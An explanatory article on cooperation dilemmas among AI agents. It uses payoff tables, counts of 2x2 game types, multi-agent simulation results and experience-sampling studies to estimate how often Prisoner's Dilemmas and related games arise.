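# How often cooperation dilemmas arise among AI agents, and when defection pays

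## What a cooperation dilemma is

A cooperation dilemma, or social dilemma, is a situation in which individual incentives can lead the parties to an outcome that all of them like less than mutual cooperation. To cooperate is to choose the action that helps the other parties, and to defect is to serve oneself at their expense, though neither term implies moral approval or blame. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the idea to explain why rival states build up weapons that neither wants to pay for, or why neighbours pollute a lake that all of them would rather keep clean. The standard models, of which the Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known, come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers now apply these models to AI systems that act for different owners or pursue different goals. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative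 Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) treats many of the ways cooperation could fail among powerful AI systems as mutual defection in a social dilemma.

### Two agents on one network link

Suppose two software agents, A and B, work for different companies and send data over the same link. When the link clogs, each agent can back off (cooperate) or keep sending at full speed (defect). If both back off, each gets 3 megabits per second. If only one backs off, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. If both keep sending, they lose packets, have to resend them, and get 1 each. In the table, A's payoff is first in each cell.

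| | B backs off | B keeps sending |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs off** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps sending** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) introduces game theory with two users of TCP, the internet protocol that makes a computer slow down when it causes congestion. The payoffs are made-up delays. If both users have correct software, each waits 1 millisecond. If both have defective software, each waits 3 milliseconds. If only one has defective software, that user has no delay and the other waits 4 milliseconds.

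Four payoffs define any symmetric game of this kind: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating against a defector (0). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

If B backs off, A gets 3 by backing off and 5 by sending. If B keeps sending, A gets 0 by backing off and 1 by sending. Sending is better for A in both cases, so defection is A's dominant strategy, an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. B's position is the same, so both keep sending and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by backing off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, each player needs to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work, and nothing about the other player's character or intelligence.

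Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that talking beforehand does not help, at least for rational players who meet once. A promise to back off does not change the payoffs, so each agent still gains by breaking it. Choosing one after the other does not help either. If B sees A's choice before making its own, B does best to defect whatever A chose. A foresees this and defects too. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither helps the other, because neither expects the help to be returned, and both lose their harvests.

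A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both agents back off, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one backs off, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium either. If both defect, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Neither has a reason to switch, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

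The other term, Pareto-inefficient, describes an outcome for which some alternative would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection is Pareto-inefficient because mutual cooperation gives both agents more. The lopsided outcomes are efficient, however unfair they look, because any change would leave the agent that has 5 with less. For Shoham and Leyton-Brown, the problem is that the game's only equilibrium is also its only inefficient outcome.

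A cooperation dilemma doesn't require selfish players, because a payoff stands for whatever the player is trying to achieve. Two agents raising money for different charities can face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if both defect, each charity gets less than it would have if both had cooperated.

### Greed and fear

Agent A has two reasons to defect. If the other agent cooperates, A gains an extra T − R by defecting (2 in the example), which researchers call greed. If the other agent defects, A avoids a loss of P − S by defecting too (1 in the example), which they call fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit that these terms refer to payoff differences and don't imply feelings. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use them to classify the classic games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, the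 Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed.

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
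|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag (cooperate)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare (defect)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter gains by defecting against a cooperator, since hunting stag together brings each of them 4 and hunting hare brings 3. But a hunter who doubts the other has good reason to hunt hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on trust. If q is the probability that the other hunts stag, then hunting stag brings 4q on average and hunting hare brings 3 for certain, so hunting stag is better on average only when q is above three quarters. At even odds, a hunter who maximises the average payoff hunts hare, and two such hunters miss the better outcome, just as two prisoners do. This problem is much easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because if one hunter can visibly commit to the stag first, the other will follow, whereas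 in the Prisoner's Dilemma the second mover would defect.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give:

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve (cooperate)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drive on (defect)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Greed favors going straight, which yields 4 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves, but fear now favors swerving, because a driver whose opponent goes straight does better to swerve and take 1 than to crash and take 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to decide. Both then expect a payoff of 2, less than the 3 they would get if both swerved, and they crash one time in four. Each driver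 also has a reason to commit to going straight before the other does, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. Clifton worries about AI systems racing to make such commitments.

The dilemma disappears when neither motive remains. For example, if the operator of the network link starts to throttle any agent that floods it, a flooder now gets 2 next to a patient agent, the patient agent gets 1, and two flooders get nothing.

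| Harmony | B backs off | B keeps sending |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs off** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A keeps sending** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Backing off is now best whatever the other agent does (3 against 2, and 1 against 0), so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Two self-interested agents will both back off and reach the outcome they like best. Game theorists often call this game Harmony. The agents and the link are the same as before and only the operator's rule has changed, so knowing that two parties compete for a scarce resource is not enough to tell which game they are playing.

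Real parties rarely have matching payoffs, and if one does better by defecting whatever the other does, that can be enough to leave both worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose A has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and B has those of the Stag Hunt. B would prefer to cooperate if A did. But if B knows A's payoffs and believes A is rational, B expects A to defect and so defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases as a variety of Prisoner's Dilemma that depends on what the players know about each other.

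### The formal conditions

Leibo and colleagues and Clifton use the same test for a two-player social dilemma. The four payoffs must satisfy all of these conditions:

- R > P: players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a cooperator would rather meet a cooperator than a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S: greed or fear (or both) gives a player some reason to defect.

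Harmony fails the last condition. The other three games pass all four.

The least obvious condition is the turn-taking one, 2R > T + S, which rules out games where the pair can do better than mutual cooperation. If the temptation on the network link rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ranking T > R > P > S still holds, so by that definition the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defection still dominates. But T + S is now 8, while 2R is only 6. If the agents alternate, with one sending at full speed while the other backs off, each averages 4, which is more than the 3 they get by always backing off together. Even without coordinating, each averages 3.25 if both independently back off at random three times out of four. It then becomes unclear what "cooperating" should mean.

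Checking whether 2R > T + S also takes more information than checking whether T > R > P > S, which requires only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. An observer has to know how much a player prefers one outcome to another, and for companies or states that is often guesswork.

### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, and tried it on a pair of players in January 1950. According to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), the mathematician Albert Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story to go with it. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's unpublished notes, a handout for an audience at Stanford, to May of that year. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses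 and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they face only token charges. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess they are worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people play the equilibrium. They had two people play the same game 100 times in a row, for pennies. The first player would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents if both had defected in every round, while full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher read this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. Nash objected that the hundred rounds made up one long game, in which each player could respond to the other's earlier moves, so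 the result was weak evidence about how people play a single round. He also found it "really striking" how inefficient the two had been.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The dispute was about the difference between what players should do, given a game's payoffs, and what they actually do. A more basic question is how often situations with such payoffs arise.

Social dilemmas may be much more common than Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that dominant strategies are rare in games that occur naturally. Stag Hunts and games of Chicken are also social dilemmas, but they have no dominant strategies. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's remark can therefore be true even if social dilemmas are common. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, write of the "ubiquity" of social dilemmas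 in social, biological and computational systems.

The payoff table is enough to determine whether defection pays only if, among other things, the players will not meet again and their choices are independent. A partner who can retaliate later changes the value of defecting now, and independence may not hold when both agents run the same program. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability r. If A counts its own choice as evidence about B's, the expected payoff is 3r for backing off and 5 − 4r for sending, so backing off looks better once r exceeds 5/7 (about 71 percent). Critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, and that whatever B does, A still gets more by sending. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

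Agents' behaviour is weak evidence of which game they are in. The players in the 1950 experiment often cooperated, although the game's equilibrium was constant defection. Two agents that fail to cooperate may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may also be in a Stag Hunt where they distrust each other, or in a game of Chicken where each waited for the other to swerve.

Whether an outcome is better also depends on whom it is better for. Sending at full speed is better for A whatever B does, but mutual restraint is better for A and B together, meaning that each prefers it to mutual defection. Adding up their payoffs would also require a common unit, a problem Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare to judging payments in currencies whose exchange rates nobody knows. People outside the game may prefer defection. Two shops whose pricing software keeps prices high are cooperating with each other, and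 their customers would be better off if one of them defected. In Tucker's story, the prosecutor sets up the prisoners' dilemma on purpose, and the bank they robbed has good reason to hope that both confess. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists exclusion and collusion among the possible harms of making AI systems better at cooperation.

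## How to tell which game a situation is, and how rare the Prisoner's Dilemma is on paper

An observer classifies a situation by filling in its payoff table and then checking which inequalities hold. The checking is mechanical. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TMGBench*, gave language models the bare payoff tables of 144 games and asked which outcomes were equilibria, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 99 percent of them exactly right. Filling in the table is harder, because it takes knowledge of what the parties want and what they are able to do. The procedure has five steps:

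1. Name the players, meaning whoever actually makes the choices.
2. List the options that each player really has.
3. Work out what happens under each combination of choices, and how much each player values the result.
4. Rank the outcomes for each player separately.
5. Compare R with P, R with S, T with R and P with S. If the payoffs are trustworthy as numbers and not just as a ranking, compare 2R with T + S as well.

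*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of high-stakes scenarios for testing language models, includes one with two rival states. Each can accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment. One state's defence minister would most like his side to speed up while the rival accepts limits, followed by mutual restraint, then both sides speeding up, and finally restraint on his side only. That ranking is T > R > P > S, so if the rival ranks the outcomes the same way, the two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

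With the same drones and the same treaty, the game depends entirely on how the ministers rank the outcomes. If both feared uncontrollable weapons more than they valued a military edge, they would rank mutual restraint first and be in a Stag Hunt. If they instead thought an all-out race was worse than falling behind, they would be playing Chicken.

This ambiguity is common. Cobben and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1, to review 1,612 entries in a repository of AI risks. It classified 604 of them (37.5 percent) as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of those to an average of about three of six candidate games. Its instructions were to be inclusive, which accounts for some of the overlap. People agree much better once a scenario states each party's preferences. Two annotators independently chose the same game for 26 of 30 finished scenarios.

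People asked to describe a Prisoner's Dilemma often describe something else. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, paid crowdworkers to write 80 such scenarios and rejected 34, many of which were Chicken or Stag Hunt. They also hired three contractors to check scenarios written by a language model. When they rechecked a sample of 20, they put the contractors' false-positive rate at 85 percent.

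Chan and colleagues found numerical payoffs hard to work with, so they asked the writers to justify three properties instead. The properties are that both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, that each party prefers to defect whatever the other does, and that one party's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense. The first two imply T > R > P > S, and the third follows from them. The third is still a useful cross-check, because a scenario in which defection hurts nobody must lack one of the first two.

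### How the steps go wrong

The first step fails when the table lists the wrong party. A defence ministry may gain budget and prestige from an arms race that leaves its country worse off. If two such ministries both prefer the race to mutual restraint, they face no dilemma, even though their countries do.

A more common mistake is to treat money, or another measurable quantity, as what the players value. For the two software agents on the network link, the payoffs in megabits are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose each owner values a megabit for the other side as much as w megabits of its own. The payoffs then become R = 3 + 3w, T = 5, P = 1 + w and S = 5w. If w is between 0 and 1/4, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it is Chicken, because an owner facing a sender would now rather back off. Above 2/3 it is Harmony, and both back off. Rivalry can also remove the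 dilemma. If each owner cares only about getting more than the other (w = −1), mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so the two gain nothing by cooperating. The payoffs in megabits are the same in all these cases, so measuring them isn't enough to tell which game the owners are playing.

When a choice hardly affects the person making it, a small consideration can determine which game is being played. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, use the example of a face mask that protects only other people. If two people care only about their own risk of infection, each is indifferent about wearing one. A little discomfort breaks the tie and produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. A dislike of being the odd one out would instead produce a Stag Hunt, and a slight pleasure in protecting others would produce Harmony.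 The difference matters for policy because, as Bruns and Kimmich warn, punishing defectors may help in some dilemmas and backfire in coordination problems.

Leaving out an option can also change the game. Suppose the network agents can also use a slower second link that always gives its user 2 megabits. An agent whose partner floods the main link now does better by switching to the second link, where it gets 2 megabits instead of 1. The agent that stays has the main link to itself and gets 5. Mutual flooding is no longer an equilibrium. In each of the two new equilibria, one agent floods and the other switches, and each agent wants the other to switch, much as in Chicken. Real parties usually have more than two options. When Chan and colleagues asked a language model for advice on scenarios with a fixed list of choices, it proposed something outside the list in 15 of 36 conversations.

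The last common mistake is to treat one round of a long relationship as the whole game. If the agents share the link every day and remember what happened, each payoff should include the effect of today's choice on later rounds, which can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. Chan and colleagues had a language model describe why the parties would or would not meet again, but the descriptions were so poor that the researchers dropped them. Several descriptions of repeated interaction assumed that the parties had cooperated this time, which the scenario was supposed to leave open.

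### Payoff tables from simulated worlds

In a simulation, the designers decide what each agent values, so the third step doesn't require guesswork. But cooperation and defection are no longer single moves, and an agent that takes a thousand small actions may be peaceful in some and aggressive in others. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes.

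In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues built the payoff table as follows:

1. They trained agents by trial and error in worlds with plentiful apples or short removals, which produced peaceful policies, and in worlds with scarce apples and long removals, which produced aggressive ones. They measured aggression by how often an agent used the beam.
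2. They labelled the peaceful policies "cooperate" and the aggressive ones "defect".
3. They drew a policy of each kind for each player, played a 1,000-step episode and entered each player's score in the matching cell of a two-by-two table.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, which gave estimates of R, S, T and P, and then checked the inequalities.

They did this for many combinations of apple supply and removal time. Most of those that produced a dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed was present because a lone aggressor could take all the apples. Fear was present because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples.

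The second game, Wolfpack, has two wolves chasing a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. Policies learned in worlds that encouraged hunting together were labelled cooperation, and those learned in worlds that discouraged it were labelled defection. Depending on the settings, the resulting payoff tables were Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts or games of Chicken, even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

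This method can miss options too, because aggression comes in degrees and the table covers only the two groups of policies the researchers chose. A policy of firing only in self-defence, for example, might do better than either. The table also omits how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming the beam takes skill, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill, although both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas.

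### Twelve symmetric games

To estimate how often these patterns would turn up if we knew nothing about the situation, we can count the possible payoff rankings. A symmetric game with four distinct payoffs has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings of T, R, P and S. Half are duplicates, because swapping the names of the two actions swaps R with P and T with S without changing the game. If "cooperate" always names the action that is better when both players choose it, then R > P and 12 types remain.

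| Type | Rankings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 1 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 1 |
| Stag Hunt types | R > T > P > S; R > P > T > S; R > P > S > T | 3 |
| Harmony types: cooperation is dominant and gives both their best outcome | R > T > S > P; R > S > T > P; R > S > P > T | 3 |
| Deadlock types: cooperation is dominant and gives both their second-best | S > R > P > T; S > R > T > P | 2 |
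| Battle types: the players do best by choosing differently, but disagree about who does what | T > S > R > P; S > T > R > P | 2 |

Based on the ranking alone, five of the twelve are social dilemmas, and three of those are Stag Hunts. In the Deadlock types, the only outcome better for one player is worse for the other. An example is two states that would both rather arm than disarm together, although the action labeled "cooperate" in the table is arming here.

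The turn-taking condition, 2R > T + S, rules out some of these dilemmas. It always holds in the Stag Hunt types because R is the highest payoff. If the four payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, it holds in three quarters of Prisoner's Dilemmas and half of Chicken games. Under that assumption, the condition lowers the share of dilemmas from 5/12 (42 percent) to about 35 percent.

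*How individuals learn to take turns* also starts from 12 symmetric games but uses a different criterion, excluding those with a uniquely efficient equilibrium as strategically trivial. This removes the Stag Hunt and leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the two Battle types. The Stag Hunt is not trivial for people who worry about mistrust, however, because mistrust can keep players from reaching its efficient equilibrium.

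### All 144 strict games

If games don't have to be symmetric, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Swapping the names of either player's options, or both players', doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times and there are 144 types. If it also doesn't matter which player is which, the 132 asymmetric games form 66 pairs, which with the 12 symmetric games makes 78. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed these 78 in 1966, and David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 in a 12-by-12 "periodic table" in 2005. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives the same totals, including the split into 12 and 66.

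The number of equilibria can be worked out by checking whether each player has a dominant strategy. A player's best reply to one of the other player's options has an even chance of also being the best reply to the other option, so half of all rankings give a dominant strategy. Both players therefore have a dominant strategy in 36 of the 144 games, exactly one player does in 72, and neither does in 36. If either player has a dominant strategy, there is exactly one equilibrium, because the other player responds to it. Of the 36 games without a dominant strategy, half have two equilibria and half have none unless players randomise. In total, 108 games have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. Wang and colleagues report the same figures.

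To find the games with a bad equilibrium, suppose that both players defect in equilibrium and that some other outcome is better for both. It can't be one that a single player could reach by switching alone, or that player would switch. It must be the outcome in which both change their choice, which can be called mutual cooperation. Each player then has R > P, because cooperation is better, and P > S, because defection is an equilibrium. Only the position of T is open, and there are four places to put it:

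- T > R > P > S, the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking
- R > T > P > S, R > P > T > S or R > P > S > T, the Stag Hunt rankings

Each player can have any of the four rankings, so 4 × 4 = 16 of the 144 games have an equilibrium that is worse for both players than another outcome. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players have the first ranking. In six, one player has that ranking and the other has one of the Stag Hunt rankings. These seven games have only the bad equilibrium, because at least one player defects whatever the other does. In the remaining nine, both players have Stag Hunt rankings, so there is also a good equilibrium.

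| | Of 144 | Of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Other games whose only equilibrium is bad for both | 6 | 3 |
| Games with a good and a bad equilibrium | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

Chicken isn't among the 16, because in each equilibrium where neither player randomises, one player gets their favourite outcome. Adding it makes 17. So the Prisoner's Dilemma is a small part of the problem even on paper, and there are far more games in which at least one player would cooperate if the other did.

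These totals depend on what counts as a different game. There are 726 types if players can be indifferent between outcomes, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024). *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (Avrashi, Givon and Fischer, 2025) sorts all two-by-two games into eleven categories by their strategic properties.

### Random payoffs and a third player

If all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the 144 types is equally likely, so the chance of a Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 in 144, or 0.7 percent. On the shorter list of 78 games, each asymmetric game is twice as likely as a symmetric one like the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the chance is still 1 in 144. The chance of a game with a bad equilibrium is 1 in 9.

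Independence means that one player's payoff from an outcome doesn't help predict the other's. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2×2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) relaxed this assumption by drawing 10,000 payoff tables from a bell-shaped distribution in which the two players' payoffs for the same outcome could be correlated. Games that dominance alone can solve, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, were the most common at every level of correlation. Positive correlation produced more games with two equilibria, and negative correlation produced more with none.

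Pangallo and colleagues did not count Prisoner's Dilemmas separately, but the extreme cases can be worked out. With perfect positive correlation, both players rank the outcomes identically. If there is only one equilibrium, it is the best outcome for both, so Prisoner's Dilemmas disappear. But in a third of these games, the best and second-best outcomes are diagonally opposite each other. Both are then equilibria, and the players can get stuck in the worse one. The share of games with a bad equilibrium therefore rises from 1 in 9 to 1 in 3. With perfect negative correlation, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, so no outcome can be worse than another for both, and there are no dilemmas.

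The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between these extremes, towards the negative end. Each player's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite, and they agree only that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so the correlation between their rankings is −0.8. A mildly negative correlation therefore makes Prisoner's Dilemmas more common than 1 in 144 games.

Zero-sum games can contain dilemmas when there are three players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied symmetric games in which three players, each with two actions, divide a fixed total. In one of these, Matching, a player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing and the others get a half each. If all three match, each gets a third. When one player always picks the same action, the other two can get a half each by both picking the opposite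 one, but a player who does so alone gets nothing. For these two, R = 1/2, T = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0, so fear alone can keep them from forming an alliance.

Of 1,000 such games that Hughes and colleagues sampled, 54 percent contained a dilemma of this kind. Their criterion was generous, since they counted a game if any of 11 fixed policies for the stubborn player, from always choosing one action to always choosing the other, put the other two players in a dilemma. Their basic definition also left out the turn-taking condition, which only 12 percent of the dilemmas met, or about one in 15 of the sampled games. The result still shows that we can't safely infer that nobody in a market faces a cooperation problem just because the market is zero-sum.

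### From paper to the world

Pangallo and colleagues defend random payoffs as a way to learn about biological and social situations whose structure isn't known in advance, and they are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else. But the resulting estimates of how common dilemmas are depend heavily on assumptions that have little to do with the world. Counting only symmetric games raises the Prisoner's Dilemma's share from 1 type in 144 to 1 in 12, and Hughes and colleagues' figure of 54 percent depends on how they chose their family of three-player games.

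People also shape real payoffs. The operator of a network link can throttle agents that flood it, and a contract can penalize a broken promise, so people have already removed some dilemmas before anyone counts them. They create others on purpose, as the prosecutor does in Tucker's story of the prisoners. Randomly drawn payoffs reflect neither kind of design, and it's hard to say in advance which kind matters more.

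Collecting descriptions of real problems instead of drawing numbers runs into the same difficulty. Of GT-HarmBench's 1,535 scenarios, 490 (32 percent) are Prisoner's Dilemmas and only 28 are games without conflict. Cobben and colleagues started from a list of risks, which is unlikely to include harmless interactions, and had a language model write a scenario for each game that seemed to fit, so the proportions reflect how easily stories about AI risk can be written as each game.

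A list of types also gives each type the same weight, however often it occurs. Computer network congestion may be a single entry even though it can arise millions of times a day, and a crisis that happens once in a century may be another. Weighting the types by how often they occur requires counting actual interactions among people, companies, states or AI agents.

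## How often people, companies and states face such dilemmas

Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, attempted such a count for everyday life. They recruited 278 members of romantic couples and 284 individuals, all adults in the Netherlands, and sent each participant a short survey seven times a day for a week, at random times between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Members of couples described their most recent situation with their partner, and the individuals described their most recent situation with anybody. This method, called experience sampling, leaves little time for memories to fade, and asking for the latest situation keeps people from picking only the dramatic ones. The couples sent in 6,766 reports and the individuals 7,248.

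Participants rated each situation on a five-point scale from *How Do People Think About Interdependence?* (Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, 2018). On this scale, conflict is the degree to which the behaviour that gives one person their best outcome gives the other their worst. The short version measures conflict with two statements. The first is that the two people's preferred outcomes conflict, and the second, which is scored in reverse, is that both can get what they prefer. A score of 1 means that their interests match, and a score of 5 means that their interests conflict.

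Conflict is rare by these ratings. Members of couples rated 7.25 percent of situations above the midpoint of the conflict scale, and the individuals rated 9.45 percent above it. The individuals reported about 25 situations each, so on average they had two or three in the week in which interests conflicted more than they matched. They also reported little uncooperative behaviour. They described their own behaviour as bad for the other person in about 5 percent of situations, and the other person's behaviour as bad for themselves in about 7 percent.

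High conflict was only slightly more common in situations with strangers than in situations overall, even though strangers have less reason to care about each other. In *Vitamin S*, Van Lange and Columbus (2021) report that participants rated 13 percent of the 728 situations with strangers above the midpoint for conflict. Only about a tenth of all situations involved strangers, so high-conflict encounters with strangers made up roughly 1.3 percent of the total. Van Lange and Columbus describe a similar pattern in a German sample.

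### What the ratings miss

Before their week of messages, the individuals had played four games for money, each against an anonymous stranger. They rated the games on the same scale before learning any of the results. In one of the four, Maximizing Difference, both players do best by cooperating, and the main reason to defect is to end up ahead of the other. Columbus and colleagues also calculated how well the players' interests actually matched in each game, from −1 for pure conflict to 1 for a perfect match.

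| Game | Actual match of interests | Average conflict rating | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.80 | 3.23 | 56.1% |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 3.20 | 78.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.20 | 2.25 | 81.8% |
| Maximizing Difference | 0.80 | 2.12 | 89.3% |

The most common kind of everyday situation had medium to high mutual dependence, mostly matching interests and equal power. Participants rated it similarly to the Stag Hunt. Columbus and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that daily life is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

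That may well be right, but it doesn't mean social dilemmas are rare, because a Stag Hunt is one. Players' interests match equally well in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, yet participants saw much more conflict in Chicken. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people notice the chance of exploitation more readily than the chance of mistrust, so the scale picks up greed and mostly misses fear. It also barely separates the Stag Hunt (2.25) from Maximizing Difference (2.12), in which a self-interested player has no reason to defect. The ratings therefore fit both a daily life full of mild Stag Hunts and one with hardly any dilemmas.

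They are also an unreliable count of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Participants gave an actual Prisoner's Dilemma an average of 3.23, barely above the midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about half the participants rated it at the midpoint or below, so counting only situations above the midpoint could miss half of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. It would also include some situations that aren't dilemmas, since two people who want exactly opposite things will report a lot of conflict.

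Columbus and colleagues caution that their measures cannot reveal the strategic structure of a situation, and that people may have faced something like a Prisoner's Dilemma but perceived something milder. They give four possible reasons: people care about each other, expect to meet again, expect others to cooperate, or believe that institutions reward cooperation.

Affection, an expected shared future or a working institution can change the payoffs so that people are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Expecting the other person to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so the temptation to defect remains, though a trusting player may not have noticed it. The ratings may therefore predict people's behavior well but still be a poor guide to what would happen without the affection, shared future or institution.

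It is unclear how accurately the ratings describe the situations themselves. For 1,781 situations, both partners in a couple rated the conflict, and their ratings correlated at 0.30, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is clearly better than chance, but low enough that one partner often saw a conflict where the other saw none. Participants also rated everyday situations after the event, so a pleasant outcome may have made a situation look more harmonious than it had been. In the laboratory games, people gave their ratings beforehand and perceived conflict was still linked to defection, so the link doesn't depend on this kind of hindsight.

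The sample also comes from one rich and well-governed country. Columbus and colleagues write that their results fit Rousseau's picture of social life better than Hobbes's "war of all against all", but that Hobbes could accept them too. He expected a strong state to align people's interests, and the participants live in one. People also choose much of their company and tend to avoid those who have treated them badly.

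### The games people see in conflicts

Most everyday situations aren't conflicts, but when people do face a conflict, they often see it as one of a few games. In *Games Groups Play*, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011) argue that people may use different games to describe the same conflict between groups, and that these perceptions affect what they do. In experiments published the next year, they asked people to express conflicts as two-by-two payoff tables. According to an interview with Halevy by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), at least 70 percent of the participants produced one of four games, although hundreds were possible. The four were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Maximizing Difference and Assurance, also called the Stag Hunt.

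Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Mental Models at Work*, explain why so few games keep turning up. Nearly everyone would rather face a cooperative opponent than a competitive one. The best outcome is then either cooperating together or competing against a cooperator, and the worst is either cooperating with a competitor or competing against each other. Two choices with two answers each make four combinations:

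| | Worst outcome: I cooperate, they compete | Worst outcome: we both compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Best outcome: I compete, they cooperate** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **Best outcome: we both cooperate** | Stag Hunt | Maximizing Difference |

Halevy and colleagues asked 413 American adults which outcomes are best and worst for them when they are "in conflict with someone else". About 84 percent chose mutual cooperation as the best, so at most about 16 percent had a Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. Some of those were probably thinking of Chicken, because 47 percent of the whole sample chose mutual competition as the worst outcome. However, the question was about conflict in general, and it's easy to give a high-minded answer when nothing is at stake.

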